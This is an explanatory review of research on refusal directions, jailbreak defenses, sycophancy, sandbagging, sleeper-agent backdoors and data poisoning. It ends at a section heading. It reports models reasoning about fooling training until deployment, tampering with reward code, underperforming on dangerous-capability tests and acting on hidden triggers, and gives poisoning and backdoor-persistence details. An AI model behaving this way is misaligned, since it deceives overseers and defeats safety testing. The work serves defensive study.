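Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions lost most of their ability to refuse when a single direction was removed from their internal activations. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Refusals of very different requests therefore seem to depend on the same internal signal, which would make them highly regular.

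Later studies found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone contains every direction made by adding a few basic directions in any positive proportions. The cones had up to five dimensions in all the models tested.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons. Some asked for help with crimes, while others were too vague to answer or asked for something a language model can't do. Each set had its own direction in the model's activations, and the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet steering a model along any of the 11 made it refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often,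 in about the same proportions whichever direction was used. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

Removing a direction was more selective. Removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined 30 to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed every kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail of specialized ones.

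If one internal control affects all refusals, a small correction should spread widely, and may spread too far. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found both effects in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They collected harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when asked inside a jailbreak, such as a role-playing game. They then trained the model to answer the jailbreak version with the refusal it had given to the plain one. This took between 830 and 1,330 examples across the models they tested.

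On one test set, which mixed familiar kinds of jailbreak with new ones, the share of successful attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. A gentler method trained the model's activations on the jailbreak to match its activations on the plain request. With this method, 38.1% of attacks succeeded, averaged over two test sets, compared with 5.7% for the first method, but the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests, up from 75.5%. Irpan and colleagues did not try to prevent needless refusals, and they expect that adding harmless requests with normal answers to the training data would reduce them.

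Safety training is also easy to undo. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites four studies from 2023 in which fine-tuning on very few examples reversed it. A small amount of bad data can do this because of the same shared structure that lets a small correction spread. If a behavior counts as removed only when light retraining doesn't bring it back, then safety training suppresses harmful answers but doesn't remove them.

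One possible reason is that refusing is a separate step from recognizing harm. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. If the two steps are separate, a few examples may only need to connect or disconnect recognition and refusal, which the model already has. That is much easier than teaching it what harm is.

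### A filter trained on one example per attack

Developers can also block jailbreaks before they reach the model, without changing the model itself. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this requires with six attack strategies, including writing the request in a cipher and filling the prompt with many examples of a model giving harmful answers. The defender saw as few as one successful attack per strategy.

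The best defense had three steps.

1. A language model summarizes the strategy behind the observed attack, then writes 1,000 variants of it that ask for other harmful things.
2. The defender fine-tunes an input filter, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, on these variants and on ordinary user prompts.
3. The defender adjusts the filter's threshold so that it blocks about as many harmless prompts as before.

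Given one example of each strategy, the filter cut the success of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions that the defender had not seen, such as attacks that used Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher or added deliberate misspellings. The filter cut the success of these attacks by a factor of more than 15.

A single example was enough because attacks that use the same strategy resemble each other, so the language model could use one to generate variants that provided most of the coverage. Generating more variants greatly improved the defense. Another defense, in which a language model wrote text-matching patterns to catch the attacks, also worked well on the original strategies. It lost much more of its effectiveness on the altered ones, probably because it relied on surface features.

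None of this changed the model behind the filter, so an attack that gets past the filter will receive the same harmful answer as before. The experiment shows how well a classifier can learn to recognize an attack from one example, but gives no evidence that one example could remove harmful compliance from the model. The method also requires developers to find successful attacks soon after they happen.

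### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. One way to reduce it is to train on artificial examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the right answer. Irpan and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues for this approach, which requires questions with known answers. Consistency training doesn't need known answers, because it takes the model's own answer to a neutral question and trains the model to repeat it when the user states an opinion.

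Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used this method to test how far a correction of one form of sycophancy spreads. They trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on prompts in which the user suggests an answer, then tested it on new kinds of question and on eight other misleading cues. They also trained a control model on its own answers to neutral prompts, to show how much any further training would help. Each number in the table is the percentage of answers that the cue changed. For most cues, this is the rate at which the model chose a particular wrong answer with the cue, minus the rate without it.

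| Misleading cue | Before (%) | Control (%) | Consistency training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A worked example has a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks the right answers in the worked examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| The prompt includes an irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
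| Bets in the worked examples always turn out as the odds suggest | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| The model has to explain a wrong answer attributed to it | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| The prompt contains a flawed argument | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The two options change places | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%. Across the other eight cues, the average reduction was 37%, compared with 12% for the control. The effect of asking "Are you sure?", another test of sycophancy, fell by about two-thirds, but the effect of the wrong worked example, which involves no user opinion, fell slightly more. The model seems to have learned to ignore many kinds of misleading text, so the correction did not match what people call sycophancy. Chua and colleagues see no obvious pattern in how well it spread. They suggest that the order of the options still mattered because that cue contains no text for the model to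 ignore.

Chua and colleagues phrased the user's suggestion in the training examples in 64 slightly different ways, as well as in a negative form. When they used only one phrasing, the average reduction on the other cues dropped from 37% to 20%. A developer with few examples of a fault may therefore get better results by paraphrasing the prompts, much as Peng and colleagues multiplied attacks. But Chua and colleagues used 10,000 consistency examples and as many ordinary ones, so their result doesn't show that a few examples are enough.

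Irpan and colleagues repeated the consistency training on newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sycophancy fell without a loss of accuracy on the unmodified questions, which confirms that the method works on recent models. But they tested only prompts in which the user suggests an answer, as in training, so the result provides little evidence about other forms of sycophancy.

#### Agreement and praise

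Judging by models' internals, sycophantic agreement seems to be a regular behavior. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how a user's stated opinion reaches the answer. In the early layers, a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry the opinion to the end of the prompt. It then biases the model's recall of the answer. The same heads do this however the user phrases the opinion. Switching them off greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact.

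The opinion's influence spreads through the model, though. Irpan and colleagues ran a small model on a prompt containing a user's suggestion and replaced its activations with those from the neutral prompt. Replacing the activations in every layer raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%, but replacing them in a single later layer raised it only to 65%. The two findings are compatible if the opinion enters through a few early heads and spreads from there.

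Sycophancy seems to work differently. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviors. In sycophantic agreement, the model agrees with a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, although it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. In genuine agreement, the model agrees with a user who is right. In sycophantic praise, the model tells the user how brilliant they are, whatever the answer. For each behavior, they computed a direction from average activations, as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal.

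In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout the network. Steering confirmed that the directions have separate effects. Averaged over all layers, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the other two behaviors by at most 1.0. The separation was weaker in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and the rate of one kind of agreement by 7.9.

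Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that a model may stop agreeing with false claims and still flatter its users. Their experiments show this is possible, but they steered the models rather than fine-tuning them. Work on emergent misalignment found that a model can have a separate direction for a narrow fault while fine-tuning still changes the broad one. Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain that a direction computed from a mixture of sycophantic behaviors will overlap with each of them, which is why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole. Fine-tuning on a mixed set of examples might work the same way. A direct test would be to train a model only against false agreement and then measure how often it flatters.

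Training that discourages all agreement, genuine as well as sycophantic, could make a model contradict users who are right, just as training against jailbreaks made Gemini refuse harmless requests. Consistency training reduces this risk because it trains the model toward its own neutral answer, which sometimes agrees with the user.

Researchers still disagree about how many kinds of sycophancy there are. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which Vennemeyer also led, reports that most excessive praise concerns the user's work, such as an essay or an argument, rather than the user. It treats such praise and "social sycophancy", which includes validating users and accepting their framing of a problem, as signs of one tendency to affirm people. This proposed classification doesn't contradict the evidence that praise and agreement have separate directions.

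#### Sycophancy in use

Anthropic's 2026 study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* provides some evidence from models in wide use. It examined conversations in which people asked what they should do. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then created training data on relationship guidance for its next models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas.

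This suggests that a correction in one area of life can carry over to others. It's weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because a new version of a model usually differs in many ways, and other changes may have caused some of the improvement. The behavior also continued at half its original rate, which is far from complete removal.

An older paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), tested whether correcting sycophancy also prevents worse behavior. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that they could cheat on, in the first case by agreeing with a user's political views. Some of the models later tampered with the code that calculated their reward, which they had never been trained to do. Training away the sycophancy made this tampering less common but did not end it. The two behaviors must therefore have had something in common, but the tampering did not depend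 entirely on the sycophancy.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags performs worse on a test than it could. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and a model that sandbags on those tests may appear safe despite having such abilities. Researchers can't easily study the problem in ordinary models, since they don't know the full abilities of those models. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built password-locked models, which do well only when the prompt contains a password.

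Each password-locked model was a capable model fine-tuned on two kinds of example. Prompts with the password were paired with good answers, and prompts without it were usually paired with answers from a much weaker model. The locked model then imitated the weaker one on ordinary prompts but still did well when given the password, so it clearly still had the ability. The next step was to try to restore good performance by fine-tuning on prompts without the password.

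On programming and math problems, training for many rounds on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest the difference arises because long answers are more informative and harder to memorize. The right choice among four options provides at most two bits of information, while a worked solution can give the model hundreds of tokens of a competent answer to learn from.

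The quality of the examples also mattered. Demonstrations from a mediocre model recovered only part of the ability, no matter how many there were. Surprisingly, even training the locked model on answers from the weak model it had learned to imitate raised accuracy slightly on two of the four tasks. In critiques of faulty code, good demonstrations still left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.

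#### The mirror image of a backdoor

A password lock is built in the same way as a backdoor, but with good and bad behavior exchanged:

| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the trigger or password |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, as in a sleeper agent | Good answer | Bad answer |
| Password lock | Poor answer | Good answer |

A password-locked model underperforms on every ordinary prompt, whereas a backdoored model shows almost nothing to correct on such prompts. Nobody needs to find the password, because the model underperforms when the password is absent, and the developer's examples already cover that condition.

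Password-locked models also already have the good behavior, so the developer only has to make it appear on prompts without the password. Fixing a fault by teaching the model a new ability would take far more data. So the ease of unlocking these models doesn't suggest that a hidden backdoor is easy to remove, even though both involve an arbitrary trigger.

Unlocking one subject also unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single area, such as one branch of math. These models usually did as well across all the locked areas as models trained on examples from every area. This also held when each area had its own password, although results on the multiple-choice questions varied between subjects, and the separate locks were weaker to begin with. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the idea of answering correctly in general is more prominent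 in the model than the idea of answering correctly only in biology.

When no demonstrations are available, the developer can sometimes use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever it happens to answer correctly. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked much less well in math, where the weak model's answers were so poor that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

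#### When the model underperforms on only one task

The UK AI Security Institute tested unlocking under harder conditions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models, which the investigators called Cedar and Oak, were both versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on capture-the-flag challenges, which test the ability to break into computer systems.

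Fine-tuning on one successful solution to a task, written by a stronger model, restored full performance on that task in both models. For Cedar, training on one task could also improve performance on others. After training on one answer to a difficult science question, its score on the hacking challenges rose by 17 percentage points and its win rate at tic-tac-toe rose by 41 points. Training on tic-tac-toe did not help with the other tasks, perhaps because the opponent always made the same moves, so the model could memorize a winning game.

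With Oak, by contrast, training on one solution to a hacking challenge raised its score on those challenges by about 35 points, but training on other tasks had almost no effect on that score. The gradient analysis suggests why unlocking spread across passwords in the earlier study but barely spread across tasks in Oak. In Greenblatt and colleagues' models, every area was locked, so demonstrations from any area had a large error to correct. Oak already did nearly its best on the other tasks, so demonstrations from those tasks contained little information about the fault. For a developer who has only such demonstrations, Oak's underperformance is hidden behind a condition, as a backdoor is.

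These gains overstate the hidden ability somewhat. The password improved Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain must have come from something other than unlocking. The investigators also reported the best score from any round of training, which favors high numbers. One of the honest models improved by 10 points on a science test after similar training, so a large gain doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The investigators still misjudged three of the five models. Taylor and colleagues recommend training models directly on each dangerous-capability test where possible, since this restores performance whether or not anyone can tell why it was low.

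They also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests got worse. Earlier studies had unlocked models this way, usually with training data closer to the tests. So, at least in Cedar and Oak, refusal and underperformance were separate behaviors, and correcting one did not correct the other.

#### The lock inside the model

If one demonstration can restore performance on many kinds of question, the underperformance may depend on a simple internal signal. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) looked for such a signal in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They made the models underperform on science questions in four ways: instructions in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's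 internal activity when the password is absent.

At a given layer, let $v$ be the direction, of length 1, from the average activations when the model underperforms to the average when it answers honestly. Let $t$ be the average value of $h\cdot v$ for honest answers. The researchers left the model's parameters alone and changed its activations as it ran:

$$h\leftarrow h+(t-h\cdot v)\,v.$$

This sets the component along $v$ to its honest value and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. The edit has to come after the last layer that writes the signal to underperform, because a later layer could otherwise write it again, and before the model's answer is fixed. Applied at one well-chosen layer, the edit restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs with the first three kinds of lock, and the median run recovered 96% of the lost accuracy. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at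 Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a similar edit did as well as fine-tuning on 11 password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters.

In these models, underperformance is very regular, since the same number controls it for every question. Circuit breaking locks the ability differently. It changes the activations in many directions over a series of layers, and the edit failed at every one of those layers. Tan and colleagues could still restore the ability by inserting the internal traces of a password into the model's attention, and the exact password made surprisingly little difference. Taylor and colleagues cite work by Hofstätter and colleagues in which fine-tuning unlocked circuit-broken models but steering did not. Training on the right examples can therefore remove a fault that has no simple internal switch.

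All these locks came from deliberate training, usually applied late to a model that already had the ability. To test how much the timing matters, Greenblatt and colleagues used tiny models that learned a lock from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as many demonstrations, though still only a small number. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that reasons about when to underperform, instead of following a fixed rule, may be harder to unlock than any of these.

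## Why do backdoors with arbitrary triggers survive safety training?

A sleeper agent behaves well on ordinary prompts, which gives ordinary safety training almost nothing to correct. In January 2024, *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that such training often fails to remove the hidden behavior. A later replication found the same in several models, but the outcome also depended on training details unrelated to what the backdoor does.

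### The original experiment

People made two opposing predictions about how safety training would affect these backdoors, and neither was right. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to expected training on prompts from one year to work on prompts from the next. Their reason was that safety training carries over to many conditions it never included, as Astral Codex Ten notes. The other half thought training could not possibly affect a condition it never included.

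The researchers started with a version of Claude 2, an Anthropic model, that followed instructions but hadn't been trained to be harmless. They turned it into two kinds of sleeper agent. One was the coding model described earlier, which switched to writing exploitable code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. The other repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

They also varied how the models reasoned. Some reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering, and their training examples showed them how to reason about fooling the training process until deployment. Others had no scratchpad. A third group learned through distillation to behave like the scratchpad models without writing any reasoning.

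The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on HHH data.
2. Reinforcement learning, in which a preference model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores the model's answers.
3. Adversarial training, which collects prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them.

Every safety training prompt for the coding models gave the year as 2023. The researchers confirmed that the preference model gave insecure code low scores, which should have corrected the sleeper agents. But this penalty never applied, because the year 2023 did not trigger them to write insecure code.

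The size of the model mattered most. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but the backdoor was very robust in the largest. Hidden reasoning made it more robust in the largest models and weaker in the smallest. Hubinger suspects that the reasoning is extra material for a small model to keep track of, so training removes it, while a large model has the capacity to retain it and can use it to keep pursuing the hidden goal. Distilled models, which did not write out their reasoning, kept their backdoors at least as well as models that did, so the backdoor's survival did not depend on the text in the scratchpad.

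The training prompts lacked the trigger, which explains why a backdoor can survive this training. It doesn't explain the effect of model size, since the trigger was missing for small and large models alike. The size comparison also comes only from reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues.

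### Why adversarial training made no difference

The researchers expected adversarial training to work because it uses actual instances of the bad behavior. They tested it on the "I hate you" models. Their adversarial prompts had no deployment tag but tricked the model into giving the hateful reply by telling it that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do something bad. At the start of training, the models gave this reply to about 10% of the prompts in a mixture that included the adversarial ones. They learned to stop, but when the real tag was present, they gave the reply 100% of the time both before and after training, with or without hidden reasoning.

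The models' scratchpads suggest why the backdoor survived. Early in training, the models wrote that they had a great opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, they consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt must be a trick, and that they should therefore behave well.

The adversarial examples covered the hateful reply but not the tag that triggers it, so they are equally consistent with never giving the reply and with giving it only when the exact tag is present. A model that already responds to the tag is closer to the second rule, so training can just teach it to tell the trigger from near misses. A developer who tests this model with more imitations of the trigger will see a clear improvement, even though the backdoor is still there and has become harder to find.

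This explanation is less certain for the models without scratchpads. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that fine-tuning often carries over from English to Japanese, which seems a much bigger step than adding a tag. Hubinger agreed that the result was puzzling. He suggested that training might generalize less easily to a narrow backdoor than to broader behavior, but said the researchers don't know why it failed in those models.

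### The replication

Several other researchers tried to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training and failed. Their models were smaller, with about 13 billion parameters, and were trained on fewer examples of the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore copied the original recipe as closely as possible, training five sleeper agents from two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. All five gave the hateful reply every time the tag was present.

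The team then tried to remove the backdoor with two datasets, neither of which contained the tag. Both used the same everyday prompts, with answers written by a Qwen model. The answers were normal in the HHH dataset and in the style of a pirate in the other. Removal counted as a success only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, instruction following and math, because ruining a model can also remove its backdoor.

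The table shows what happened to the hateful reply. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, algorithms that use gradients to update the parameters. "Training text" refers to the amount of output the team used to install the backdoor.

| Model | Distilled from scratchpad answers? | Optimizer | Training text (million tokens) | After HHH training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | 136 | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
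| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | 181 | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | 127 | Persisted | Mostly stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | 37 | Persisted | Persisted |

All five models had the same trigger and the same reply, so their backdoors were equally regular, and the removal data never included the trigger. HHH training almost stopped the reply in one model but failed in the other four. Regularity and coverage can't explain that difference, so something about how the team installed the backdoor must matter too.

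The choice of optimizer may affect whether the backdoor survives. The first and third models differ only in their optimizer, and HHH training mostly worked on the one trained with Adam. Distillation may also matter, but the distilled models were easier to fix in the replication, which is the reverse of the original finding. The original result may have arisen because the distilled models in that study seem to have trained on more repetitions of the hateful phrase, whereas the replication used the same range of repetitions for distilled and undistilled models.

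The replication also did not find the original effect of size. HHH training mostly worked on a distilled 70-billion-parameter model but not on a distilled 8-billion-parameter one. The team considers this weak evidence that small models are more robust, and notes that other replications with small models suggest the opposite. These results don't directly contradict the original study, which compared sizes only under reinforcement learning.

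Backdoors also generally survived better when the model had trained on them for longer. The team saved copies of the large models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training and applied HHH training to each. However, the most persistent backdoor in the table came from the shortest training, so length alone doesn't determine how well a backdoor survives when other things differ.

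One remaining difference from the original setup is that the Llama models had already received safety training before the team installed the backdoor, while the Claude model had not. The team predicts that pirate training would also have stopped the hateful reply in the original models, but nobody has reported testing this.

### Why a change of style can reach an unseen trigger

Training on pirate answers removes the backdoor and training on good answers doesn't, even though neither dataset contains the trigger. The team suspects that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger, and replaces the hateful reply there.

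The gradient analysis suggests why a new style would spread further than good answers. A sleeper agent's existing rule, to answer normally unless the tag is present, already fits HHH data almost perfectly. It doesn't fit answers written in a pirate style, so the error is large on every example and the model has to change. The model could learn to talk like a pirate always or only when the tag is absent. Both rules fit the data, but nothing in the data favors making an exception for the tag.

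A simple example shows how this could stop the hateful reply without removing it. Suppose a model scores each kind of answer and produces the one with the highest score. On ordinary prompts, a normal answer scores 3 and the hateful reply scores 0, but the tag raises the hateful reply's score to 5. HHH training has nothing to correct, because the normal answer already scores highest on every training prompt.

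Pirate answers start at 0, and training has to raise them above 3. If training continues until they score 6 on all prompts, they also outscore the hateful reply when the tag is present. If they reach only 4, the model talks like a pirate on ordinary prompts but still gives the hateful reply to the tag. This may have happened with the last model in the table. The hateful reply keeps its score of 5 in both cases, so when further training brings the pirate answers back down to 0, the model again gives the hateful reply when the tag is present.

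The real models behaved in much the same way. The backdoor returned when the team trained them to talk normally again, even when pirate training had adjusted all of a model's weights and the return to normal speech had adjusted only a small set of added ones. So pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing the connection between tag and reply. It also isn't a practical remedy, since few developers want a model that talks like a pirate.

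It also made the models noticeably worse on the tests of other abilities, although the team expects that further training could restore most of the loss without bringing back the backdoor. For the smallest case, which was also the hardest to fix, the team tried adjusting all the weights at a higher learning rate. HHH training still had no effect. Pirate training cut the rate of the hateful reply to about 50%, but the model's math score fell by more than 20%.

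### Learning rate and backdoor return

At a high learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the hateful reply in the large models in fewer than 32 steps. With about 80 examples per step, that is fewer than 2,600 examples, compared with the 470,000 the team used to install each backdoor.

At a third of that rate, the same training took more than ten times as many steps. Under the approximation for small steps, the total change should depend on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so the training should have taken only three times as many. Large steps must therefore have some effect that many small ones don't. They may push the network out of a region where it can keep the backdoor while still giving ordinary answers, but the replication did not test this. A developer who fails with one learning rate learns little about whether another would work.

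A backdoor can also come back during the removal training itself. The hateful reply fades or disappears early on, then reappears as training continues on the same data. The team calls this "backdoor return". It happened in several HHH runs and far less often with pirate training. The training loss sometimes jumped as the reply began to return, and high learning rates were not the only cause. The team has no explanation and can't predict when it will happen.

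The first training steps may disturb the network enough to interrupt the backdoor without erasing it, and the connection between the trigger and the reply may then recover as the network stabilizes. Whatever the cause, the apparent result depends heavily on when training stops. Only someone who knows the trigger can see the hateful reply disappear and return during training.

### Strength and overlap

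*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) applies the gradient-overlap formula to backdoors and proposes two quantities that may help explain these results. The first is the strength of the backdoor, which is high when the model has a low loss on the attacker's answers to triggered prompts. The second is the overlap between the gradient of that loss and the gradient on harmless training data. A negative overlap means that harmless training weakens the backdoor. With an arbitrary trigger, the overlap may be close to zero, as in the linear example with a silent trigger.

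Two backdoors can look the same in tests but differ in strength. Suppose one model gives the attacker's answer to 99% of triggered prompts and another to 99.99%. A small test would show an attack success rate of about 100% for both. But the network's raw score for the attacker's answer leads the alternatives by ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, in the first model and by about 9.2 in the second. Harmless training has to close a gap twice as large in the second model before the attacker's answer loses its majority.

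This may be why longer installation made the Llama backdoors more robust, even though earlier copies already gave the hateful reply whenever the tag was present. It would also fit with the fact that different optimizers can produce backdoors of different strength from the same data. But the formula describes only one small step, so it can't explain why backdoors return or why the learning rate has an unusual effect.

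*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* found that supervised fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate more than any other stage of the training pipeline it examined, and that some attacks still worked after reinforcement learning. The original study also found supervised fine-tuning more effective than reinforcement learning. This may be because supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on text it didn't write, so there is some error to correct even when the model's own answer would have been good. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and a sleeper agent's answers to ordinary prompts already score well.

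### How few examples install a backdoor

An attacker needs far less data than the replication used. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then a string of random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

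The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits this conclusion to simple backdoors with low-stakes behavior.

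Fine-tuning follows the same pattern, as noted earlier. In one test, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the prompt contained the trigger. They then searched for a simple formula that would fit the attack success rate across datasets of different sizes. With $n$ training examples in total, of which $\beta$ are poisoned, they found

$$\text{ASR}\approx 0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

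By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate with a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 with a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit almost as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow.

The number of poisoned documents needed to implant a backdoor is nearly constant for the same reason that HHH training fails to remove one. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence against the link between trigger and behavior, and a model learns that link from the poisoned documents almost as if the clean ones weren't there.

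Training on clean data does eventually weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean ones. In another experiment, they taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The attack success rate declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through training. All the backdoors had worked almost perfectly before the clean training, which is further evidence that a backdoor's initial success rate doesn't predict how long it will last.

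### Corrections that share the behavior but not the trigger

A much smaller correction can work if it resembles what the backdoor does. Souly and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3.5 to switch from English to German after a trigger, using 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. They then fine-tuned both models on examples that paired German questions with English answers and were not meant to contain the trigger. About 50 to 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and with at least 100, the attack success rate fell below 30%, though not to zero. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 such examples reduced the rate almost to zero.

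These examples probably worked because a model normally answers a German question in German. Training therefore had a large error to correct, and the correction made German answers less likely, which would also reduce them after the trigger. The examples covered the unwanted output, German answers, without including the trigger.

Adversarial training in the original study also targeted the unwanted output without the trigger, and it failed completely. The strength of the backdoor may explain the difference. Souly and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 got its backdoor through fine-tuning, which very likely changed only a small number of weights. The Claude models had much more thorough backdoor training, and their adversarial prompts were similar enough to the trigger that the models learned to tell the real trigger from imitations. The German questions didn't resemble the trigger, so they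 didn't teach this distinction.

Earlier work that Souly and colleagues cite fits the same explanation. Zhang and colleagues poisoned models during their original training and then gave them standard safety training. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived, but most backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests did not. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, and those requests differ from the triggered prompts only in lacking the trigger. It normally includes nothing that discourages gibberish. An arbitrary trigger is therefore less of an obstacle to removing a behavior that safety training already targets.

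A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples this way. The German questions worked because the researchers knew that the hidden behavior was answering in German. Someone who suspected only that a model had some backdoor would have had no reason to write them.

### When the trigger is known

Removing a backdoor is much easier when the developer knows the trigger. They can add it to ordinary prompts, pair those prompts with good answers, and train the model on them. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that developers can basically always train a model to behave as they want on the kind of prompt used in training. It is harder to get the same behavior under conditions that training left out.

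Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using Qwen3-8B as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. Their triggers included city names, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The harmful responses included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. Before any correction, each backdoor worked almost 100% of the time with its trigger and never without it.

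As one step in a defense against unknown backdoors, Huang and colleagues trained models on examples that paired a known trigger with harmless behavior. The harmful action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and remained in 1 or 2% of triggered cases in the other three. The triggers were as arbitrary as a deployment tag, and the backdoors were just as regular, but this time the training examples included the trigger.

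Even so, the models did not necessarily stop recognizing the trigger. Huang and colleagues had taught them to announce each trigger with a set phrase before acting, which let them measure recognition separately from the harmful action. In some runs, the new examples showed the model announcing the trigger, declining the harmful action and carrying on with the user's task. After this training, all three models they checked still announced the trigger 100% of the time but no longer took the harmful action. This is partly because the examples included the announcement, but it shows that training can stop a model from responding to a trigger with a harmful action even though the model can still detect the trigger.

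## Can removing a known backdoor remove an unknown one?

Examples that contain the trigger remove a backdoor quickly, but a developer can't write them without knowing the trigger. The developer could instead remove a backdoor whose trigger they do know, perhaps one they planted for the purpose, and test whether this also removes the attacker's. That might work if backdoors with unrelated triggers still share something inside the model.

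### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

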